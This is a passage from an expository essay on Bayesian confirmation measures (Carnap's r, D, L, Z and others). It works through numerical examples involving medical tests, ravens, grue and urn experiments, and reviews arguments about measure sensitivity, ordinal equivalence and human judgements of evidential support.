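Carnap himself may not have needed an adjustment, because firmness already extends deductive logic. The posterior is 1 whenever the evidence proves the hypothesis and 0 whenever the evidence refutes it. The difficulty arises only when we want increase in firmness to extend deductive logic too.

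### Dividing by the value of a proof

One way to make all proofs equal is to divide a measure by the value it would have if E implied H. For r, this value is P(E)P(¬H), and since r is P(E)[P(H|E) − P(H)], the division cancels P(E):

r(H,E) / [P(E)P(¬H)] = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(¬H)

If E lowers the probability of H, the corresponding value is the one r takes when E refutes H, which is −P(E)P(H). Dividing r by the absolute value of this gives [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(H). Together, the two formulas define Z, the relative-distance measure. Z is 1 when E proves H, −1 when E refutes H, and 0 when E is irrelevant to H.

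When E supports H, Z is the proportion by which E reduces the probability that H is false. A positive narrow test lowers the probability that the patient is healthy from 0.9 to 0.1, so Z is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. For a positive broad test, Z is about 0.44. In the die example, Z is 1 for "two" as evidence for "not one" and 0.4 for "one or two" as evidence for "one". Z therefore ranks the first case higher, where the evidence proves the hypothesis.

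Crupi and colleagues show that the same procedure turns seven different measures, including D, R, S, r and those of Mortimer and Nozick, into Z. This happens because each of the seven, with R shifted so that its neutral point is 0, is D multiplied by a factor that depends only on the priors of H and E. Dividing a measure by the value it would take if E implied or refuted H removes that factor. The agreement therefore follows from how the measures are built, and we can't conclude from it that their inventors were looking for Z.

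Nicholas Rescher had already noticed Z and drawn its graph in 1958. He preferred Z multiplied by P(E), which again penalizes rare evidence. For supporting evidence, his measure equals r divided by P(¬H), so it still gives "not a diamond" 13 times the value of "seven of spades" as evidence that a card is black.

### The case for Z

Z satisfies both the symmetry principle and the principle about proofs, while L satisfies only the principle about proofs. Crupi and colleagues illustrate the difference with machines that identify cards with 95 per cent accuracy. One machine reports whether a card is a jack, another whether it is a face card, and another whether it is an ace. Both H and E are reports, so neither strictly implies or refutes the other. The table assumes that the machines' errors are independent.

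| Evidence | Hypothesis | r | D | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack" report | "Face card" report | 0.048 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| "Face card" report | "Jack" report | 0.048 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| "Ace" report | "Face card" report | −0.014 | −0.12 | 0.46 | −0.47 |
| "Face card" report | "Ace" report | −0.014 | −0.056 | 0.50 | −0.47 |

Crupi and colleagues think a "jack" report should support a "face card" report more than a "face card" report supports a "jack" report. They see no reason for direction to matter with the "ace" and "face card" reports, which are almost incompatible. On this view, Carnap's r gets the second pair right and the first wrong, D and L do the opposite, and only Z gets both right.

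Crupi and Tentori (2013), in *Confirmation as partial entailment*, turned this into a uniqueness theorem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a measure must depend only on the probabilities of H, of E and of both together, and must satisfy the Final Probability principle. If its value also stays the same when supporting evidence and the hypothesis are contraposed, and when counter-evidence and the hypothesis are swapped, the measure must be ordinally equivalent to Z. Without Final Probability, other measures would qualify too. Crupi and colleagues give the example of Z divided by the absolute value of r, which has all the required symmetries but doesn't give every proof the same value.

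The theorem fixes the ranking but not the numbers. Raising the absolute value of Z to a positive power and keeping Z's sign gives another measure with the same symmetries. With a power of 2, small changes count for less and a positive broad test has a value of about 0.2. Crupi and colleagues suggest that experiments could help choose the power. Z itself, with a power of 1, predicted people's judgements better than its rivals in one of their experiments.

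### Doubts about Z

The theorem is convincing only to someone who wants degrees of confirmation to behave like degrees of implication. Mura (2008), in *Can Logical Probability Be Viewed as a Measure of Degrees of Partial Entailment?*, argues that implication itself combines two ideas, one of which is that the conclusion repeats part of the information in the premises. The two ideas always agree in deductive logic, but Mura finds that no single measure captures both when implication is partial. Inductive probability fits the other idea but conflicts with the idea of repeated information. He develops a different measure for repeated information, which violates the axioms of probability. The goal of extending deductive logic may therefore be too vague to determine a single measure.

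Z also gives surprising results for hypotheses that are already very probable. If evidence raises a probability from 0.98 to 0.99, it removes half of the remaining doubt, so Z is 0.5. A positive broad test has a lower Z, 0.44, even though its D is 0.4 rather than 0.01 and its L is 9 rather than about 2. Z's ranking makes sense as a measure of how far the evidence goes towards settling the question, but it is hard to accept as a measure of how much we have learned from the evidence.

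Fitelson, who prefers L, argues in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021) that Z has a serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a more general limit, that Z's values for successive pieces of evidence can be made to add up only if every piece supports the hypothesis or every piece counts against it.

Z uses different denominators for rises and falls in probability, which makes mixed evidence awkward to handle. Suppose one finding always removes 80 per cent of the doubt about H and another always halves the probability of H. Starting from 0.5, the supporting finding raises the probability to 0.9 and the opposing one then lowers it to 0.45. In the other order, the probability falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.85. But the probability of H given both findings can't depend on which we heard about first, so the Z value of at least one finding must change once we know the other. The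 same is true of any pair of one supporting and one opposing finding.

Suppose a patient with a prior of 0.5 takes two strep tests with independent errors, one positive and one negative. If the positive result comes first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and Z is 0.8. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and Z is only 0.44. L is 9 in either order, and D happens to be 0.4 in both. A laboratory could hardly use Z to describe the quality of its test, because Z depends on whether an opposing result came first.

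Huber's objection goes further, since it applies to every measure. In *Reply to Crupi et al.'s 'Bayesian Confirmation by Uncertain Evidence'* (2008), he is willing to concede that Z, or else L, correctly captures the concept of degree of confirmation, but he denies that the concept is of any use, because it "sees disagreement where there is nothing but agreement" about everything that matters. For example, two doctors might start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 for an illness and both reach 0.9 after the same test. Z is 0.8 for the first doctor and 0.5 for the second, although they now agree about the patient and would choose the same treatment.

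This is a fair warning against using a degree of confirmation to guide action, since the posterior is enough for that. But the doctor who started at 0.8 relied more on the patient's history, and if the laboratory withdrew the result, the doctors would again give different advice. A measure of what the test contributed is therefore useful, even if Z isn't always the best one.

### Where symmetry is an advantage

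Carnap's measure is better suited to cases where neither statement serves as evidence. One such case is measuring coherence, for which Koscholke compared it with Shogenji's ratio. The two measures can differ greatly for statements that agree completely. If two witnesses independently name the same person out of 1,000 equally likely suspects, their statements about who is guilty are equivalent. Shogenji's measure is then 1,000, while Carnap's r is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. For two equivalent statements about the outcome of a fair coin toss, Shogenji's measure is 2 and r is 0.25, its maximum. Carnap's measure seems too low for the witnesses, since their statements could not fit together any better.

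A different approach avoids this by measuring *relative overlap*, the share of cases where both statements are true among those where at least one is. That share is 1 for the witnesses and for the coin. In the clinic, it is 80/180 for illness and a positive broad test and 18/102 for illness and a positive narrow one, so overlap agrees with r and disagrees with Shogenji. But overlap has difficulties with larger sets. *New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence*, by Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann, starts from the known result that adding a statement to a set can never increase its plain overlap, because the extra statement can only reduce the cases where all are true and add to the cases where at least one is.

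Statements can also overlap without making each other more probable, whereas r is positive only if they do. A falling barometer and a coming storm seem to fit together well, but if K already includes the drop in air pressure that causes both, they may be independent, in which case r is 0.

Population geneticists use Carnap's formula for *linkage disequilibrium*, the tendency of two gene variants to occur together. They take the share of chromosomes that carry both variants and subtract the product of the separate shares. If half of the chromosomes carry variant A, 40 per cent carry variant B and 30 per cent carry both, the result is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Symmetry is appropriate because neither variant is a hypothesis about the other. (Geneticists usually write this quantity as D and reserve r for the correlation, so their letters are almost the reverse of the ones used by philosophers.)

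The subtraction also behaves simply over time. When parents pass on their chromosomes, the stretch between the two genes may break and rejoin, so that the variants at the two places come from different parental chromosomes. Let *q* be the probability of this. In a large population that mates at random, without selection, the share of chromosomes with both variants in the next generation is

(1 − q)P(A and B) + qP(A)P(B)

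Subtracting P(A)P(B) leaves the old linkage disequilibrium multiplied by (1 − *q*). For genes on different chromosomes, *q* is 1/2, so a disequilibrium of 0.1 falls to 0.05 after one generation and 0.025 after two.

In 1964 the geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed dividing linkage disequilibrium by the largest value that the frequencies of the two variants allow. This resembles the step from r to Z, but the result is symmetric. Z divides a positive r by P(E)P(¬H) even when E is more probable than H and so cannot imply it. Lewontin's measure divides by the smaller of that product and P(H)P(¬E). In the example with variants A and B, the smaller product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and dividing 0.1 by it gives 0.5. For "jack" and "face card" his measure is 1 in both directions, because being a jack implies being a face card.

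Data analysts use the same formula, under the name *leverage*, to find products that customers tend to buy together. The computer scientist Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed it in 1991 to judge rules that programs extract from databases.

| Pair | Purchases with each | With both | Expected if independent | Leverage (r) | Lift (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and butter | 3,000 and 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 0.06 | 2 |
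| Caviar and champagne | 10 and 100 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.00079 | 80 |

*Lift*, the analysts' name for the ratio measure R, is higher for caviar and champagne. Leverage is higher for bread and butter, which occur together in 600 more purchases than chance would predict, compared with about eight for caviar and champagne. A shop arranging its shelves will usually care more about those 600 purchases, so the weight that r gives to common events is useful here. But leverage doesn't show which product leads to the other. Forty per cent of bread buyers also buy butter, while 60 per cent of butter buyers also buy bread, and a shop deciding which group to offer a discount needs these two percentages as well.

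## Standard arguments and human judgements

Philosophers use confirmation measures to explain particular judgements about evidence, such as the judgement that a black raven seems to support "all ravens are black" more strongly than a white shoe does. Many of these explanations work with some measures and fail with others. Fitelson named this the *problem of measure sensitivity* in his 1999 paper and illustrated it with seven well-known arguments. The table gives his results, with similar arguments grouped. "Works" means only that the conclusion follows if we use that measure. The argument may still have a false premise.

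| Argument | r | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenkrantz on irrelevant conjunction | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Earman on irrelevant conjunction | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Eells on grue | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Gillies's version of Popper and Miller | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Horwich and others on ravens and varied evidence | Fails | Works | Works | Works |

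Only D works in every row. Carnap's r fails only in the last row, where the arguments assume the Final Probability principle. Fitelson had found no compelling reason to prefer D to L, so he did not conclude that D was the right measure, and he later came to favour L.

### Irrelevant additions

If evidence confirms a theory, it usually also confirms the theory combined with an unrelated claim. Clark Glymour's example is the Stark effect, the splitting of spectral lines by an electric field. It confirms quantum mechanics, so it also confirms the conjunction of quantum mechanics and the claim that the president of the Mormon church is infallible. Bayesians usually accept this but add that the evidence confirms the conjunction less than it confirms the theory alone.

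Earman's argument needs only some decrease. Rosenkrantz's gives the exact amount, and we can derive it for r from the form r(H,E) = P(H)[P(E|H) − P(E)]. Let X be the added claim, and suppose that it makes no difference to how well H predicts E, so that P(E|H and X) = P(E|H). Then

r(H and X, E) = P(H and X)[P(E|H) − P(E)] = P(X|H) × r(H,E)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives the same result for D. For example, one spade in 13 is an ace, so when the evidence is that a card is black, r and D are both 13 times as high for "spade" as for "the ace of spades".

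L falls only from 3 to 2.04, so Rosenkrantz's argument fails for L although Earman's works. However improbable X is, L for the conjunction can't fall below P(E|H) / P(E), which is R for the original hypothesis and equals 2 here. This weakens the reply when we use L. According to Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013), the reply is supposed to explain why people think the evidence doesn't support the conjunction at all, by saying that the support is too small to notice. That is plausible for r and D, which approach zero as X becomes less probable. But a positive broad test has an L of 9 for "ill", and L stays above 5 even if we add an absurd conjunct.

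Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) extended the reply to hypotheses that make the evidence more probable without implying it. They use the same condition as the derivation, that E is as probable given H and X as it is given H alone. Under this condition, adding X to H lowers r, D and L as long as H leaves X uncertain.

Brössel also considers evidence against H, which by the same reasoning should count less against "H and X". After a negative broad test, r is −0.064 for "ill" and −0.032 for "ill, and a coin tossed elsewhere landed heads". Z is −0.76 for both, because the result reduces each probability to about 24 per cent of its former value. Z therefore violates the extended requirement, but this seems a minor fault, since it isn't obvious that a negative test should count less against the longer hypothesis when it reduces both probabilities by the same proportion.

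### Black ravens and white shoes

Hempel's ravens paradox starts from the idea that a black raven supports "all ravens are black". By the same reasoning, a white shoe supports "all non-black things are non-ravens", since it is neither black nor a raven. The two statements are logically equivalent, so a white shoe should also support "all ravens are black", which seems wrong.

The standard Bayesian answer is that the shoe supports the hypothesis, but only very slightly, because there are so many more non-black things than ravens. For example, suppose we draw an object at random from a collection of 1,000 that we know contains 10 ravens and 900 non-black things. We also know that either all the ravens are black (H) or only five are, and each possibility has a prior of 1/2.

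| Kind of object | Number if H is true | Number if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 10 | 5 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 5 |
| Black non-raven | 90 | 95 |
| Non-black non-raven | 900 | 895 |

A black raven is twice as probable if H is true, so drawing one raises the probability of H to 2/3. A non-black non-raven, such as a white shoe, is only slightly more probable if H is true.

| Object drawn | P(E) | Posterior of H | r | D | R | L |
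|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 0.0075 | 0.667 | 0.00125 | 0.167 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Non-black non-raven | 0.8975 | 0.501 | 0.00125 | 0.0014 | 1.003 | 1.006 |

Carnap's measure is the same for a black raven and a white shoe. This follows from its addition rule, not from the particular numbers. The number of ravens doesn't depend on H, so r is zero for "the object is a raven", and the values for a black raven and a non-black raven must cancel. The number of non-black things doesn't depend on H either, so the values for a non-black raven and a non-black non-raven, such as a white shoe, must also cancel. The black raven and the white shoe therefore both have the r of a non-black raven with the sign reversed.

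A small change to the example makes the shoe the stronger evidence according to r. If there are six black ravens instead of five when H is false, and one fewer black non-raven, r falls to 0.001 for a black raven and stays at 0.00125 for the shoe. Yet a black raven still raises the probability of H more, to 0.625 compared with 0.501 for the shoe. Paul Horwich infers stronger support from the higher posterior, which is invalid if support is measured by r.

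The equal values make sense if we read r as half the expected change in belief. Before the draw, asking "Is it a black raven?" will change our confidence in H by the same average amount as asking "Is it a non-black non-raven?" The first question will probably get an uninformative "no" and the second an uninformative "yes", but the less likely answer to either would be more informative. The paradox, however, is about what a particular raven or shoe supports once we have seen it.

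Other assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mat Coakley, give r a better result. Suppose that the number of ravens and the number of black non-ravens are both independent of H. If H is false, some ravens are white instead of black, but the rest of the collection is the same. A white shoe is then irrelevant to H, while a black raven still supports it. Every relevance measure with the right sign, including r, gives these results. These assumptions also seem more natural, because there is no reason to expect fewer white shoes in a world with white ravens.

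How we found the object also matters. Suppose we deliberately pick a raven from the original collection and check its colour, or pick a non-black thing and check whether it is a raven. H now implies the favourable result in both cases. If we calculate r given K, which includes how we chose the object, r is 0.125 for finding that the raven is black and about 0.0014 for finding that the non-black thing isn't a raven. Most people expect this order. But Carnap's general formula also multiplies these values by P(K)², which is 0.0001 for picking a raven and 0.81 for picking a non-black thing. The value for the non-black thing is then about 90 times the raven's, which is another reason to prefer the version of r without that factor.

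Some background knowledge changes the answer on every measure. Hájek and Joyce give a case, based on one of Good's, in which a flock of 1,000 birds contains either 950 ravens, all but one of them black, or just 10 ravens, all black. If a randomly chosen bird is a black raven, that is strong evidence that the flock has 950 ravens, and therefore evidence against H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black. In another of their cases, we know that 900 of the birds are black ravens and the rest are white, but not whether any of the white ones are ravens. Observing a black raven is then no evidence for or against H, while observing a white bird that isn't a raven supports it. So the instinct that black ravens must be better evidence than white things is unreliable.

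### Varied evidence

Horwich's treatment of varied evidence also depends on posteriors. The encyclopedia's example is the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants seems better evidence than finding it in tigers and lions, because closely related species are more likely to share a gene anyway. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 0.3, and the probability of finding the gene is 0.6 for tigers and elephants and 0.8 for tigers and lions. The posterior is then 0.5 given the first finding and 0.375 given the second.

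Carnap's measure agrees in this case, with values of 0.12 and 0.06, because the hypothesis implies both findings. It can disagree when the hypothesis doesn't imply the findings.

For example, suppose the laboratory's test often misses the gene in elephants.

| Positive results | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers and elephants | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0375 |
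| Tigers and lions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.075 |

The varied results are better evidence once we have them, but r is twice as high for the others. As with the clinic's broad test, r favours the result we were more likely to get.

### Grue, and a case against induction

Goodman's word "grue" works like "blite", with green and blue in place of black and white. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds observed so far are green. Eells aims to show that the observations can still support the first hypothesis more strongly.

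The simplest form of this idea assumes that "green" has a higher prior. When a hypothesis implies the evidence, both r and D are proportional to its prior, so they give more support to "green". L does too, though not in proportion. R gives the two hypotheses equal support. But the encyclopedia notes that the philosophers who pointed this out didn't find it very illuminating. We still need a reason to give "green" the higher prior, and a confirmation measure can't supply one.

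In 1983 Popper and David Miller argued that evidence never gives inductive support. They divided a hypothesis H into two parts, "H or E" and "H or not E", which together are equivalent to H. The evidence E proves the first part. They took the second part to be the content of H that goes beyond the evidence, and E can never raise the probability of this part.

In the clinic, the two parts of "ill" are "ill or positive" and "ill or negative". A positive broad test raises the probability of the first from 0.18 to 1 and lowers that of the second from 0.92 to 0.5.

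| Hypothesis | r | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill or positive | 0.131 | 0.82 | 5.56 |
| Ill or negative | −0.067 | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| Ill | 0.064 | 0.4 | 5 |

Donald Gillies's version requires the support for the two parts to add up to the support for H. This requirement holds for r and D, but the two values of R multiply to about 3 instead of 5. L is infinite for "ill or positive", so its two values don't combine to give the support for H either.

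This result shouldn't count in favour of r or D unless one accepts Popper and Miller's conclusion. We can accept the addition but reject their interpretation, because it rests on a weak assumption about the second part. "Ill or negative" began with a high probability mainly because most patients test negative, and a positive test rules that out. The fall from 0.92 to 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a positive test fails to support illness.

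### Requirements that conflict

Fitelson's table left open the possibility that D was right, since every argument in it works for D. Brössel ruled out this easy solution by adding two requirements. One is that proof should receive the highest possible value and refutation the lowest. The other, from Huber, is that if one hypothesis is more informative than another, and the evidence leaves it almost as probable, then the evidence should confirm it more. Huber measures informativeness by P(¬H) and uses this requirement to argue that confirmation can lead us to the most informative true theory.

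| Requirement | r | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant additions reduce support | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant additions reduce counter-evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A higher posterior means more support | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof and refutation get the extreme values | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A more informative hypothesis wins if nearly as probable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

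No possible measure can satisfy the last two requirements together. Learning that a card is a spade proves both "the card is black" and "the card isn't a diamond", so the requirement about proof gives both the maximum value. But Huber's requirement gives "black" the higher value, because both end up with a probability of 1 and "black" is more informative, with a prior of 1/2 instead of 3/4.

Counting the "yes" entries is a poor way to choose a measure, because the count depends on how many versions of each puzzle we include. The conflict between the last two rows is more informative. D equals the posterior plus P(¬H), minus 1, so it is higher when the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence and when the hypothesis says more. L and Z reach their maximum whenever the evidence entails the hypothesis, however little the hypothesis says. Someone choosing a measure has to decide which of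 these aims matters more.

### How philosophers have responded

One response is to rely only on results that hold for every reasonable measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia does something like this by limiting its discussion of the paradoxes to results that D, L and Z share. Many of these results would still hold if we added r, including those about surprising predictions and irrelevant additions. We would mainly lose comparisons between pieces of evidence that the hypothesis doesn't imply, but such evidence includes most medical test results and statistical data.

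Anyone who defends a single measure has to reject some of the standard arguments. On Brössel's list, choosing D means rejecting the idea that confirmation extends deductive logic, and choosing L means rejecting Huber's argument about informative truths. A popular argument may be wrong, but the defender needs a reason to reject it besides its conflict with the chosen measure.

A third response is to accept several measures as complementary, as Joyce does. Brössel finds this attractive and notes that Carnap had made a similar, more general point. Carnap observed that scientists had often argued fiercely over how to define a concept until they realised that they were defining different ones. His own distinction between firmness and increase in firmness is an example.

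Brössel adds that pluralists can't simply accept every formula in the literature. They have to show that science needs at least two notions of confirmation, and give a criterion for excluding formulas that don't represent an important kind of support. This demand is fair, because otherwise a pluralist could choose whichever measure gives the desired answer to each puzzle. Saying in advance what the measure is for would help prevent this.

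According to the encyclopedia, the variety of measures made Colin Howson, Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng sceptical or dismissive about a quantitative theory of confirmation. We can describe how a test changed a patient's probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.5 without combining the two figures into a degree of confirmation, but it is hard to avoid comparing amounts of confirmation altogether. On the standard answer to the ravens paradox, for example, a shoe supports the hypothesis less than a raven does, and we can't express this with the probability-raising test alone.

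### When the order is not enough

Writers on confirmation usually treat ordinally equivalent measures as the same. Fitelson does so explicitly, and others do so when they replace L with Kemeny and Oppenheim's version to avoid infinite values. Vassend (2017), in *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, objects that a ranking leaves out information we often need.

He compares it to a race. If we know only the order in which three runners finished, we can't tell whether the winner was far ahead. For that we need their times, such as 10, 14 and 14.5 seconds. Similarly, suppose a measure gives three hypotheses the values 0.91, 0.9 and 0.1. We would like to say that the evidence supports the first two about equally and the third much less. But an ordinally equivalent measure could give them the values 3, 2 and 1, and if the two measures are really the same, we can't conclude anything from the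 sizes of the gaps.

Vassend suggests treating two measures as the same only if one is a stretched or shifted version of the other, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius. The relative sizes of the differences between values then stay the same, so we can set a threshold for a substantial difference. He cites Royall's attempt to set one for likelihood ratios. Royall used an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. Drawing three white balls, with each replaced before the next draw, is eight times as probable if all the balls are white as it is if half are. Royall took 8 as the threshold for "pretty strong" evidence.

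Vassend's *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis* (2017) adds that a ranking isn't enough if we want to compare average degrees of confirmation. For example, raising D to the fifth power gives an ordinally equivalent measure, since a larger D always has a larger fifth power and the sign stays the same. But it reverses the order of the clinic's two tests when we average the sizes of the values for positive and negative results.

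| Test | Average size of D | Average size of D⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.032 | 0.0066 |
| Broad | 0.128 | 0.0016 |

The first column gives the expected change in belief, 2|r|. So the case for using r to rate questions depends on D's actual values, not only on the ranking D produces. That seems acceptable, because D measures changes on the ordinary probability scale, whereas its fifth power has no obvious meaning.

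A drawback of a stronger notion of equivalence is that it seems to assume that people's beliefs have a precise numerical structure. Vassend replies that people need a measure that supports more than a ranking only if they want to average degrees of confirmation or say that one is much larger than another.

### An experiment with urns

In an experiment published in 2007, Katya Tentori and colleagues tested how well several measures match people's judgements. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each of 26 participants, the experimenters secretly selected an urn at random and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly the result affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B.

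The task separates the measures well because the prior changes with every draw. The table shows what happens for urn A if the first three balls are black. N is Nozick's measure, P(E|H) − P(E|¬H).

| Draw | Probability of urn A | r | D | L | Z | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First black | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.375 |
| Second black | 0.667 to 0.806 | 0.085 | 0.139 | 2.07 | 0.42 | 0.385 |
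| Third black | 0.806 to 0.899 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 2.15 | 0.48 | 0.395 |

Someone whose judgements follow D or r should find each black ball weaker evidence than the last, while someone whose judgements follow L, Z or N should find each one slightly stronger evidence than the last.

In the original analysis, L (in Kemeny and Oppenheim's version) did better than several rivals, including D, N and r. Crupi and colleagues then used the same data to test Z and the other measures on their list. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between its values and each participant's ten judgements, then averaged the correlations across participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judgements rose and fell exactly in line with the measure, and 0 would mean no such relation.

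| Measure | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| L | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Nozick's N | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Mortimer's | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Christensen's S | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Carnap's r | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior came last, and Z, L and N all did significantly better, so the participants were not simply reporting how probable each urn had become. They seem to have distinguished increase in firmness from firmness, a distinction that Carnap's first edition had blurred.

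The results are less decisive about which measure of increase is best. Z predicted the judgements of 18 of the 26 participants better than L did, for both urns, but the difference between their average correlations was not statistically significant for urn A and only borderline for urn B. The evidence against r is stronger. Z did better than r for 21 participants on urn A and 19 on urn B, and the difference in average correlation was significant for both urns.

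N's good performance suggests why r did badly. N is r divided by P(H)P(¬H), so the two differ only in how they treat the prior of the hypothesis. As the participants became surer which urn it was, r shrank towards zero, but their judgements apparently did not shrink in the same way. D shrinks too, and it did about as badly as r.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the main objection to r, that it gives more weight to more probable evidence. N also violates the Final Probability principle, yet it came close to L. The draws were also a poor test of that principle, because neither colour was ever very improbable. In a better experiment, people would compare positive results on the clinic's narrow test and its improved version, which differ in r but not in posterior probability.

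### What people's judgements can show

The experiment used only twenty-six people and one pair of urns, so it provides limited evidence about human reasoning in general. Crupi and colleagues also tested Z on data that had already favoured L, so their analysis was not an independent replication. They calculated the probabilities from the contents of the urns and the earlier draws, but the participants may have had different probabilities in mind. If some participants updated too cautiously, a measure could fit their judgements because of that caution, even if it misdescribed how they judged confirmation.

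Correlations also depend on a measure's exact formula. Squaring the values of Z while keeping their signs would leave the ranking it produces unchanged but could change its correlation with the judgements. The experiment therefore compared particular formulas rather than families of ordinally equivalent measures, so Vassend's objection is relevant here too.

Other studies used less artificial material. Crupi and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Daniel Osherson and others on arguments about familiar animals, such as inferring that one kind of bird has a biological property because another does. People didn't generally find such an argument equally strong when its premise and conclusion were swapped, which counts against r and R as descriptions of their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2002 study by Lo and colleagues in which most people, including children, considered varied evidence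 stronger.

In 2010 Mastropasqua, Crupi and Tentori found that people's judgements of impact still correlated highly with Bayesian measures when the evidence was uncertain, as with ambiguous pictures. In 2016 Tentori, Nick Chater and Crupi compared judgements of impact with judgements of probability on the same material, and found the judgements of impact more accurate and more consistent over time. If that result holds generally, people may find it easier to judge increase in firmness than firmness itself.

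None of this settles how people should measure support, since many people can make the same mistake. Crupi and colleagues point out that people often depart from the rules of probability, and they don't claim that anyone calculates Z in their head.

Experiments can nevertheless test whether people share the judgements that philosophers' arguments start from, such as those about the aircraft and the gliders or about jacks and face cards. Philosophers often assume this agreement without testing it. If most people don't share a judgement, the philosopher needs another argument. If most do, anyone defending a measure that conflicts with it has to explain why those people are wrong or what else they might be judging.
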